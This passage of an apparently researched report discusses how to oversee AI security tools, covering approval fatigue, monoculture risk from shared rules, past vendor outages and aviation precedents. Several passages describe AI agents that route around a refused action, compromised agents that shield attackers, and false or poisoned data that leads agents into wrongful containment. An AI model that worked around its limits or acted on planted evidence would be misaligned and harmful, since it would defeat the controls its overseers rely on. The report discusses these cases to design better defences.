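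Analysts often overruled the assistant because they had information it lacked. Fifteen of the alerts it could not settle involved the same pattern, a connection that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed them as benign because students at the university often set up such connections. Such local knowledge is a strong reason to ask a person, although the team could turn it into a rule after several identical cases.

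The assistant also showed its evidence in a form that analysts could check quickly. At first it reported search results in its own words, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. Use rose sharply after Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the original sources. However, analysts chose whether to use the assistant and had no time limit. They also added no actions that the assistant had not proposed, so their review did little to correct any excessive caution on its part. Banstola and colleagues did not independently check who was right.

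The design of the approval screen can affect how accurately people judge alerts. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, gave 12 analysts and 12 graduate students simulated alerts with AI advice. They judged 65 per cent correctly when the advice came with only a measure of confidence, and 82 per cent when they could also open a written explanation. Novices sometimes accepted fluent explanations uncritically. Each person judged only four alerts per format. Because nobody worked without advice, the experiment does not show whether advice helps.

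In another experiment, described in *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants recognised none of the false alarms without the tool's guidance, and 54 per cent of them when the tool pointed once to the relevant features of the alert. Few studies have examined how such signals change analysts' decisions, according to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026).

### What repeated prompts do to reviewers

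None of these experiments tested people approving actions for a full work shift. The nearest evidence comes from coding agents, which ask permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the company replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

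The testers were not security analysts, and they had no real project to protect. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most prompts with automated checks. Still, 50 prompts is an eighth of the number in the 400-request example, and the dangerous command was meant to be obvious.

Anthropic's figures from ordinary use suggest that people pay attention to some requests. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. They may reject a plan because they want different work done, not because it is dangerous. Even so, a SOC might get more careful decisions by asking once about a whole incident response than by asking about each step, provided the request lists every machine and account affected.

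Uninformative approval requests weaken human control further. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If approving an action takes one click but refusing it requires filling in a form, people could therefore approve it because that is easier.

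A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that a tool should have more autonomy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. In Mohsin and colleagues' formula, a tool gets more autonomy as analysts trust it more. If a vendor estimated that trust by counting approvals, tired staff could raise the tool's autonomy without meaning to.

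### Which oversight suits which action

Some critics would largely replace prior approval with supervision. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap* (2026), Steve Tidwell, a threat manager in the aerospace industry, calls human reviewers a "rubber stamp" for fast-moving agents. He wants people to oversee the agents' limits instead of each action, but he offers no measurements, and his plan includes an early stage in which a person approves every recommendation. The evidence supports the narrower claim that approval is a poor control for actions that are frequent, urgent and easy to reverse.

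| Action | Oversight that can work | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop or disable an ordinary account | Supervision with rollback | Delay helps the attacker, and staff can soon undo a mistake |
| Isolate a domain controller | Prior approval, with a narrower block in the meantime | A mistake can stop the whole company |
| Permanently delete email or wipe a computer | Prior approval | Nobody can undo a mistake, and quarantine removes the urgency |
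| Change code on a live system | Prior approval | The company usually has hours |
| Isolate hundreds of machines in quick succession | Limit fixed in advance | Each isolation looks harmless by itself |
| Close an alert as harmless | Sampling afterwards | There are too many to approve |

Prior approval and supervision differ most when nobody answers. A tool that needs prior approval lets the attack continue, while a supervised tool acts anyway and any mistaken action stays in place. Neither outcome is acceptable for a domain controller, so the tool could take a smaller step first. In the 2 a.m. case, it could immediately block the laptop's connection to the server and ask the engineer whether to isolate the server itself.

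Supervision has an advantage that the experiments did not measure. When a tool wrongly disables an account, the account's owner is likely to phone the help desk, so the team learns of the mistake even if its analysts have stopped paying attention. If a server goes offline at night, it's possible that nobody will phone, and supervision then depends on the kind of watching that Bainbridge thought people do badly. The team in the case study by Mohsin and colleagues made a similar distinction by automating the isolation of computers and having people supervise critical responses.

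Staff can set limits in advance, in the daytime and with no attack under way, so they don't have to decide quickly. Such limits suit outcomes that a company can name beforehand, but people can write them too loosely. Anthropic found that about half of active users of its command-line coding tool had created a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any code to run.

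An agent may also find a way around a limit. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another path when someone refuses a request. A tool that isn't allowed to isolate a server might instead disable the accounts the server needs to run, which would have much the same effect. A limit should therefore cover the outcome as well as the command.

Reviewing a sample of actions afterwards can't prevent the harm those actions cause, but it gives the reviewer time to examine each one. A person who reviews 50 of 400 actions over a shift has almost ten minutes for each. If 5 per cent of the actions are wrong, the sample has a more than 90 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. If 1 per cent are wrong, the chance is about 41 per cent over one shift and 93 per cent over five. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether a tool should keep its autonomy.

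Reviewers should also sample the alerts that a tool has dismissed, because no one sees these when approving the tool's actions. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) used a benchmark to test AI methods for sorting alerts. It reports that the methods missed 40.4 per cent of attacks and that a new design still missed 3.1 per cent.

A SOC can test its reviewers as well as its tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user catches. A company could add a few false containment requests to each shift and use software to stop approved ones from taking effect. If the approver accepts most of them, the company learns before an outage that its approval rule offers little protection.

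### An experiment to decide between them

Researchers could compare the four forms of oversight by giving security analysts the same simulated shift. An attack would continue in a test network while they worked, so slow approval would have consequences. The researchers would randomly assign analysts to approve actions beforehand, supervise and reverse them, write limits before the shift, or review a sample of actions afterwards. Some shifts would include 40 requests and others 400, and both experienced and junior analysts would take part.

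*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) already uses part of this design, comparing rules people set in advance with approval of each action and with automated review. However, its participants have no professional software background, and its agent performs everyday tasks such as spending money and sending messages.

The main result should be the total harm from attacks and wrongful actions, because accuracy alone would not count the harm done when a correct answer comes too late. To measure over-trust, the researchers could ask some analysts to record their own judgement before seeing the tool's. Only some should do this, because *Trusting the Tool* reports that recording a judgement first itself reduces over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes a suitable measure, the share of correct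 first judgements that wrong advice overturns. It also notes that earlier studies disagree about the effect of time pressure, so the researchers should vary the deadline.

The experiment would need to be larger than Bono's. Suppose approvers catch 46 per cent of wrongful actions and supervisors catch 60 per cent. Each group would need about 195 wrongful actions to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each 400-request shift contained four, that would take 49 analysts per group, or nearly 200 in all. More would be needed in practice because one analyst's decisions tend to resemble each other. Bono recruited 167 people, but his task took each of them only about 20 minutes.

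If supervision caused less total harm than approval for laptops, even at 40 requests a shift, a standard should not require approval for them. If approval caused less harm for servers only when an analyst was already on duty, a rule for servers would have to specify staffing or a maximum response time. If approvers missed most wrongful server isolations even with few requests and plenty of time, the case for compulsory approval would fail, and a standard would have to rely mainly on fixed limits.

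## Do uniform rules prevent failures or spread them?

Sharing fixed limits across all products can remove a mistake from every one of them, but it also spreads any mistake in the limits themselves. The closest evidence about this risk comes from cases in which security vendors sent a faulty file to many customers at once.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on each computer it protects. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can see and block activity that an ordinary program can't. But a fault there can crash the whole computer.

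The company changes the sensor in two ways, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). It releases new versions of the program, which include its AI models, in stages, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out small files called Rapid Response Content, which tell the sensor what behaviour to look for. In July 2024 these files did not go through the same staged release. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to one of them:

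1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor version that could detect a new class of attack. The definition of this feature listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The company's tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. So did the first files for the feature, which worked normally in March and April.
3. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that required the sensor to check a real value in the 21st field. The company's validation software passed the file because it assumed that the sensor would have 21 values.
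4. On each computer that received the file, the sensor tried to read the missing value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.
5. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Computers that connected later were safe, but staff had to repair those that had already crashed, at first by hand. About 99 per cent of sensors were back online by 29 July.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. The disruption was disproportionately large because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services.

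The outage shows how widely a single mistake can spread when customers give a tool deep access and let the vendor change it remotely. An AI tool that can isolate computers has similar reach, and a bad model or detection rule could arrive in the same way. The outage is not evidence of how often AI tools make bad decisions, because an AI decision did not cause it. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the patterns in the faulty file, and the company describes such files as "separate and distinct" from its AI detection. The sensor had not judged the computers to be under attack, so this was not a wrongful containment action either.

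Certification did not prevent the outage. CrowdStrike puts each new sensor version and the content files that exist at the time through Microsoft's certification programme. The faulty file came out five months after the version that introduced the feature. For a product that changes this often, a certificate would have to cover both the product and how the vendor tests and releases updates.

### Two cases in which the tool attacked harmless files

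On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that mistook svchost.exe, a normal part of Windows XP, for a virus. Many legitimate programs use this file, but malicious software often hides in it too (Krebs, 2010). When McAfee's product tried to remove the supposed virus from thousands of computers, they restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. Unlike the CrowdStrike outage, this failure came from a security tool wrongly acting against a harmless file.

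InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reports that a faulty McAfee update caused 50,000 computers to fail at one multinational company, where technicians had to repair each one by hand. A third of the hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients who did not have traumatic injuries. McAfee estimated that the update affected less than half of 1 per cent of its business accounts, although other reports suggested a larger problem. In *McAfee* (2010), a report by the news agency AFP, the company blames a recent change to its testing system for letting the update through.

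Microsoft Defender had a similar failure on 13 January 2023. A rule meant to stop Office documents from running dangerous commands wrongly matched harmless files, and Defender deleted them. Most were shortcuts, the icons people click to open programs. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that a corrected update stopped the deletions but did not restore the shortcuts. Microsoft had to supply a separate script that recreated them for many of the affected programs.

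Customers' own settings limited the damage. Defender deleted shortcuts only for customers who had set the rule to block activity, not for those who had switched it off or set it only to record what it would have blocked. If an industry standard had required blocking mode, the mistake would have reached every customer that installed the update.

### A precaution the industry already knew

These cases also support common rules, because the vendors could have limited the damage with an already familiar precaution. After the McAfee failure, eWeek's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* described how companies could test an update on a few machines before installing it everywhere. Fourteen years later, CrowdStrike listed releasing this kind of file in stages among the lessons from its own outage.

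If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed, assuming it still took 78 minutes to discover and withdraw the faulty file. The other computers would have waited two hours for the new detection. This delay could matter when an attack is already spreading, but the file was meant to gather information about possible new techniques, so waiting would probably have done little harm.

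CrowdStrike has since added stages and given customers more control over when they receive these files, and Microsoft later set its own requirements for security vendors. A common rule could have required staged release earlier. It would still have left each vendor free to write its own software, so one vendor's mistake would have reached only its own customers.

### Ten vendors or one shared rule

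A rule that makes products behave alike is different. Suppose ten vendors each have a tenth of the market, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of an error that hits all its customers. The average share of the market hit in a year is

10 × 10% × 1% = 1%

Now suppose all ten adopt one shared detection rule. It prevents their separate errors, but it has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of failing in every product at once. The average share hit is

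100% × 0.5% = 0.5%

The shared rule halves the average damage but greatly increases the chance of a disaster.

| | Ten independent vendors | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the market hit per year | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance that at least one vendor's customers are hit | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| Chance that at least two vendors' customers are hit | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the whole market is hit | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 200 |

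Over 200 years, the independent vendors would have about 20 separate failures, and the shared rule would fail about once. That one failure would affect as many customers as ten of the separate ones. The shared rule therefore does less harm unless an outage that affects everyone at once harms each customer more than twice as much as a separate one.

It could easily be that harmful. When a third of Rhode Island's hospitals turned some patients away, the others could still take them. If every hospital's computers had failed, those patients would have had nowhere nearby to go. Repairs would also take longer, because every customer would need technicians on the same day.

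The example favours the shared rule by assuming that it prevents all of the vendors' separate errors. If it prevented only half of them, the remaining errors would affect 0.5 per cent of the market on average. Adding the shared rule's own 0.5 per cent would bring the total back to about 1 per cent, so the rule would create the risk of a market-wide failure without reducing the average share of the market affected.

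### How independent the vendors really are

The example may also overstate the differences between the ten vendors' products, since real products could share AI models, training data or other components. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. Counting providers can therefore make a group of products look more varied than it is.

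*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this in a forecasting test. A standard way to express the result is the number of fully independent forecasters that a group is worth:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. For agents using models from different families, ρ was 0.396, so ten of them were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.396), or about 2.2, independent forecasters. Ten agents using the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4. These numbers don't carry over directly to security tools, because they come from forecasting questions rather than security alerts, and products also differ in their software and their customers' settings. But they suggest that letting vendors set their own limits would not guarantee independent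 failures.

Suppose a widely used model has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of causing the same error in all ten products. The whole market would then fail about once in 500 years even without a common rule. With the shared rule, it would fail once in 200 years, which is 2.5 times as often but a much smaller difference than the table shows.

Products can vary without being less accurate. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Black and colleagues showing that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. Two security tools with the same error rate may therefore isolate different harmless computers. The paper also summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation using it and still leave society worse off than less precise but independent judgements would. A committee that chose the most accurate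 detector for everyone could have the same effect.

### The monoculture argument

Security specialists had this debate about Windows two decades ago. In farming, a monoculture is a single crop variety grown over a wide area, so one disease can destroy all of it. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that Microsoft's dominance had created the same danger in computing. They cited a figure of 94 per cent for Windows' share of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Self-spreading programs such as Slammer could move quickly between machines because nearly all the machines had the same weaknesses.

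Geer and colleagues distinguished between redundancy and diversity. A spare computer helps if the first breaks down by chance, but if both have the same flaw, one attack can disable both. Protecting against such an attack requires different products. Likewise, a hospital gains little from using a second security tool to check the first if both use the same detection rule, because they will misjudge the same server.

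The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had a stake in the issue and had warned about Microsoft during the antitrust case against the company. But InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes Geer as saying that a world running only Linux "would be just as bad".

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found three flaws in the argument against software monocultures, although he had helped write the original report. First, computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, updates and other defences. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity requires money and expertise, and experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two. Third, two or three products provide little diversity compared with the hundreds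 of potato varieties grown in South America, and an attacker may need to break into only the weakest product.

His first objection fits the Defender case, in which different settings protected many customers. But it is also a reason to be careful with common rules, which could remove those differences. His second objection supports some sharing. If a small vendor would write a poor system for approving actions, its customers may be safer with a widely tested one, even though a flaw in the shared system would affect more companies.

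Geer's answer to a related objection is the most useful for writing a standard. *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004) argues that the danger comes from shared code, and that a shared protocol, an agreed way for computers to communicate, is not a monoculture. His example was attacks on software that used a common network-management protocol. He attributed the breadth of the problem to a specification so complicated that almost everyone relied on one piece of software to implement it.

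A behavioural limit can resemble either the protocol or the code. Suppose a standard requires a named person to approve the isolation of a login server. If each vendor writes its own software to enforce this, a bug in one product affects only that product's customers. If all members of an industry alliance use one company's software, a bug there could block approvals, or allow unapproved actions, in all their products. Geer's example also suggests that standards should be simple, because vendors are more likely to rely on the same ready-made code when a rule is hard to implement.

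Common tests carry a similar risk. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases for its new feature all used the wildcard that hid the fault. If every vendor had to pass the same 12 tests, they might all miss the same problem. An assessor could reduce this risk by changing some tests each time and asking vendors to add their own.

### What attackers could learn from published limits

Attackers can also read a standard and predict how tools will respond. Suppose a standard capped automatic isolation at 50 computers an hour at each customer. An attacker who infected 500 of one customer's computers at once would know that at least 450 would stay connected for the first hour unless a person stepped in. If customers set their own caps, the attacker would have to guess. Writing about Windows, Geer made the general point that attackers need less skill when they only have to know one target well.

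A complete ban on tools restricting a domain controller would give attackers even more reason to take one over, because it could become a safe place to attack from. Letting tools apply a narrower block while a person decides on full isolation gives attackers less to exploit.

Some attackers might instead try to cause a security tool to harm its owner. For example, they could plant false evidence that leads the tool to isolate a login server, without having to take over the server themselves. Security agents routinely examine material that attackers have made. Mitra, Patel and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgenticCyOps* that a compromised agent may also protect the attacker from the systems meant to detect the intrusion.

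Tests confirm that such manipulation is possible. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment where false system data led AI agents to damage the computer systems they were managing. Cleaning the data beforehand blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested one language model, GPT-4o mini, on security tasks under 48 conditions, and some manipulation still worked against each of four defences. GPT-4o mini is small and now old, so newer models may do better or worse.

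Neither experiment shows how often attackers succeed against products in use. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents for running networks and IT systems, cautions that the available evidence, much of which comes from other kinds of agents, provides no estimate of safety in live operations.

The danger also depends on how readily an agent acts. *OpenSec* (2026), a test of agents that respond to attacks, reports that GPT-5.2 began containment at the fourth step of a simulated incident, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70 per cent of the incident before acting. Early action can stop a real attack before it spreads, but it gives the agent less time to notice false evidence. *OpenSec* warns that attackers may deliberately trigger wrongful containment in agents that act too readily.

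A standard would increase this risk if it required every tool to contain a threat automatically whenever the tool's confidence exceeded a certain level. An attacker who learned how to push confidence above that level could use the same trick against every customer. A rule that only forbids or delays actions limits what a deceived tool can do, but it may let a real attack run for longer.

### Common outcomes with different designs

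Supporters of common rules have a good reply to much of this. A standard can specify an outcome without prescribing how to achieve it. For example, it can prohibit tools from acting on their own to isolate a company's last working login server. One vendor might leave that power out of its product, and another might add a separate program that counts the working servers before each action. A fault in one design would not affect the other.

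*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a design in which the AI model can analyse an incident freely, but a separate layer lets it take only actions from a closed, audited list. The list itself should differ between products, because one careless entry in a common list would let every tool take the same dangerous action.

Another reply is that the thresholds can stay private. A standard could require every customer to cap automatic isolations but let each one choose the number. An attacker would know that a cap exists but not whether it is 20 computers or 200.

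Keeping detection thresholds secret gives only limited protection, however, because an attacker can buy a product and test when it reacts, or find the customer's settings after breaking in. Secrecy also makes products harder for buyers to compare. A vendor could publish its rates of wrongful actions and missed attacks, and show the exact thresholds only to an assessor. A sound limit on a tool's actions should still work if an attacker learns about it. For example, knowing that a tool can't delete backups gives an attacker no new way to delete them.

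### Which rules carry the risk

The risk of a market-wide failure depends mostly on whether a rule makes products share code, data or decisions, and on what happens when the rule is wrong.

| Common rule | Risk of failing everywhere at once | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same detection model or rule file | High | One false match can trigger every product on the same day |
| Contain automatically above a set confidence level | High | One way of deceiving tools may work on many customers |
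| Enforce limits with the same software | High unless the software is small and well tested | One bug reaches every product |
| Never isolate more than a published number of machines | Medium | Attackers can plan around the number |
| Get approval before isolating a login server | Low to medium | Vendors can build it differently, but attackers may exploit the delay |
| Never delete backups or change the tool's own permissions | Low | Vendors can enforce it differently, and it rarely helps an attacker |
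| Release updates in stages | Low | It limits the damage from other mistakes, at some cost in speed |
| Keep a log and provide a way to undo actions | Low | Neither requires the tools to make the same decisions |

Banning a useful action usually does damage more gradually than a faulty detection rule does. A faulty rule can isolate computers at thousands of companies within minutes, even if nobody is attacking them. The ban does harm only when an attack makes the banned action necessary. But if an attack hits many companies at once, the same ban could keep all their tools from taking that action. A standard that contains bans therefore needs a quick way to suspend any that turn out to be wrong.

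Most of the limits proposed as a common minimum are in the lower part of the table. The monoculture argument is therefore a strong objection to a common detector or confidence threshold, but a weak one to a short list of forbidden outcomes that each vendor enforces in its own way.

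## What aviation has standardised and what it has left to manufacturers

Airliners have automated systems that act within seconds and pilots who may disagree with them. Aviation has a common rule on which of them has final authority when avoiding a mid-air collision, but not on how far a pilot may push the controls. This suggests that safety does not always require such a rule.

### The Überlingen collision

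On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft. If a collision looks likely, the two units coordinate opposite manoeuvres by radio, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The air traffic controller is not involved.

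BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend"; the crew starts down two seconds later | TCAS: "climb"; the pilot is already starting down |
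| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed the conflict between the instructions. The copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying then pulled back slightly and the descent stopped getting steeper, but the controller repeated his instruction a second later and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told the crew that the Boeing was to their right when it was to their left.

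The BFU blames the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it instead of TCAS. It also blames the Swiss air traffic company for letting one controller work alone at night while a colleague rested. Another cause was that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* explains that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted ambiguous international rules differently. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict between TCAS and a controller, but the rules remained ambiguous.

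### A rule that every crew must follow

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, afterwards made it explicit that a pilot must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller has ordered something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who learns that a crew is responding to TCAS must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. Pilots trained in the United States already put TCAS first, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account of the accident.

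The rule works only if everyone follows it, as the altitudes in this collision show. The controller had left the Boeing at 36,000 feet, and the two aircraft collided 1,110 feet below that. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it.

| | Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | Tupolev follows the controller and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing follows TCAS and descends | The aircraft move apart | Both descend and collide |
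| Boeing stays level, as the controller left it | The Tupolev passes above | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |

The aircraft could have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or if both had followed the controller. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller. TCAS reacts within seconds and coordinates both aircraft, which are good reasons to choose it, but it protects a crew much less if the other crew doesn't follow it too.

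Security tools rarely depend on each other in this way across companies. If a hospital's tool isolates a laptop, it makes little difference what a bank's tool would have done. Conflicts do occur within a company. Microsoft warns, for example, that a customer's script could restore an account its product had just disabled. The company needs a single order of precedence for its tools and staff, but another company could safely choose a different one. The Überlingen collision is therefore a better argument for a common way to set the order of precedence than for requiring every company to use the same order.

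The exception is a machine that two organisations can control, such as a customer's server that an outside security firm also monitors. If the firm's tool isolates the server and the customer's tool reconnects it, each may be following its owner's rules. The two organisations would need to agree in advance which instruction takes priority, but they could do this in a contract, without an industry-wide rule.

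### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Aviation has no comparable rule for flight controls. In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements. In normal operation they will not let the aircraft bank beyond 67 degrees or exceed 2.5 g (two and a half times the normal force of gravity), however far the pilot moves the stick. They also keep the wing from reaching the angle at which it would stall. If important sensors or computers fail, the system drops some of these protections and gives the pilot more direct control.

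Boeing took a different approach with the 777, its first airliner with fully computerised flight controls, which entered service in 1995. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel becomes harder to turn. The resistance is a strong warning, but the pilot can override it by using enough force.

Airbus's approach lets a pilot who is about to hit a mountain immediately pull all the way back, without having to judge how much force the aircraft can withstand. Boeing's allows for emergencies that its engineers did not foresee. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 pulled about 5 g while recovering from a dive over the Pacific. The aircraft lost parts of its tail but landed in San Francisco. A strict limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, although limits on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

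A strict limit can also do harm when the computer has false information. In 2008, faulty data about the wing's angle to the airflow led the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push its nose down twice in level flight, injuring more than 100 people. An attacker could cause a similar problem by planting false evidence for a security tool that staff cannot override.

Regulators certify both designs because they regulate the strength and behaviour of the aircraft more than the philosophy behind its controls. Every airliner's structure must withstand at least 2.5 g, whoever makes it. When a design has a feature that the general rules don't cover, the regulator writes "special conditions" for that model. The conditions for Airbus's load limit, for example, require that the pilot can still reach at least 2.5 g, so that the pilot can use all the strength the rules require the aircraft to have. The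 manufacturer must then show that pilots can fly the aircraft safely, both normally and after failures.

A security standard could treat overrides in the same way. It could require a tool to protect the last working login server, and let each vendor choose whether the tool always blocks isolation of that server or allows it only when a named engineer deliberately overrides the protection. The vendor would have to show that whichever design it chose works under attack.

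Pilots can cope with the difference partly because the law requires them to qualify on each type of large aircraft. A SOC analyst may use five vendors' products without formal training in any of them. Security therefore needs common labels and controls more than aviation does, even if the limits vary.

### How the 737 MAX gave one function too much authority

Certification works less well when the regulator relies on the manufacturer's account of what a function can do. Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX because its larger engines changed how the plane handled at steep angles. When a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down without the pilots' approval.

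In the original design, MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to slower flight, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so a single sensor could trigger a movement more than four times as large. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

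Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and had judged the result catastrophic. Many airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled US regulators about the expansion of MCAS.

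False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Before letting the 737 MAX fly again in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required MCAS to compare two sensors, to activate only once each time the angle became too high, and to leave pilots enough control to overcome it.

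Although MCAS was not an AI system and nobody was attacking it, a security vendor could make the same mistake. It could classify automatic isolation as low-risk when it covers only laptops, then rely on that assessment when extending it to servers. Aviation already had a detailed system for matching checks to risks, so the case is not a simple argument for more rules. The system failed because the regulator did not adequately check the maker's judgement of severity or the maker's later changes. A standard for security tools would need to require a new assessment whenever a vendor widened a tool's authority, and someone other than the vendor should check the severity of the most dangerous actions.

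### One failure in a billion hours

The method Boeing applied to MCAS starts from the worst effect a failure could have. The more severe the effect, the less often the failure may happen and the more checking the software needs. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, sets out the levels of software checking in DO-178C.

| Category | Worst effect of the failure | Highest accepted average rate per flight hour | Software level |
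|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew near its limits | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

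The billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of their systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse and assumed that each might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Each failure could therefore contribute

(1/1,000,000 × 1/10)/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per hour just by flying the aircraft. If a system works for n hours without failing, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n per hour. Confirming the one-in-a-billion rate would therefore take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to fly that many hours.

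Engineers can combine the measured failure rates of separate hardware parts. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Software doesn't wear out, so DO-178C sets no failure rate for it. Instead, the software's assigned level determines how thoroughly the maker must check it. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D. At Level A, for instance, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome, and engineers must be able to trace the code back to a requirement.

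A learning system doesn't fit this method well. No engineer writes the numbers inside a neural network to meet a requirement, so there is little to trace. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acknowledges in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully through requirements. Their behaviour may also change with the data, the operating context or an update to the model.

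Updates weaken the statistical evidence too. A vendor might want to show that its tool wrongly isolates a critical server in fewer than one in a million containment actions. It would need about 3 million actions without such a mistake. At 200,000 actions a year across all its customers, collecting that evidence would take 15 years, and each new model would at least partly reset the count.

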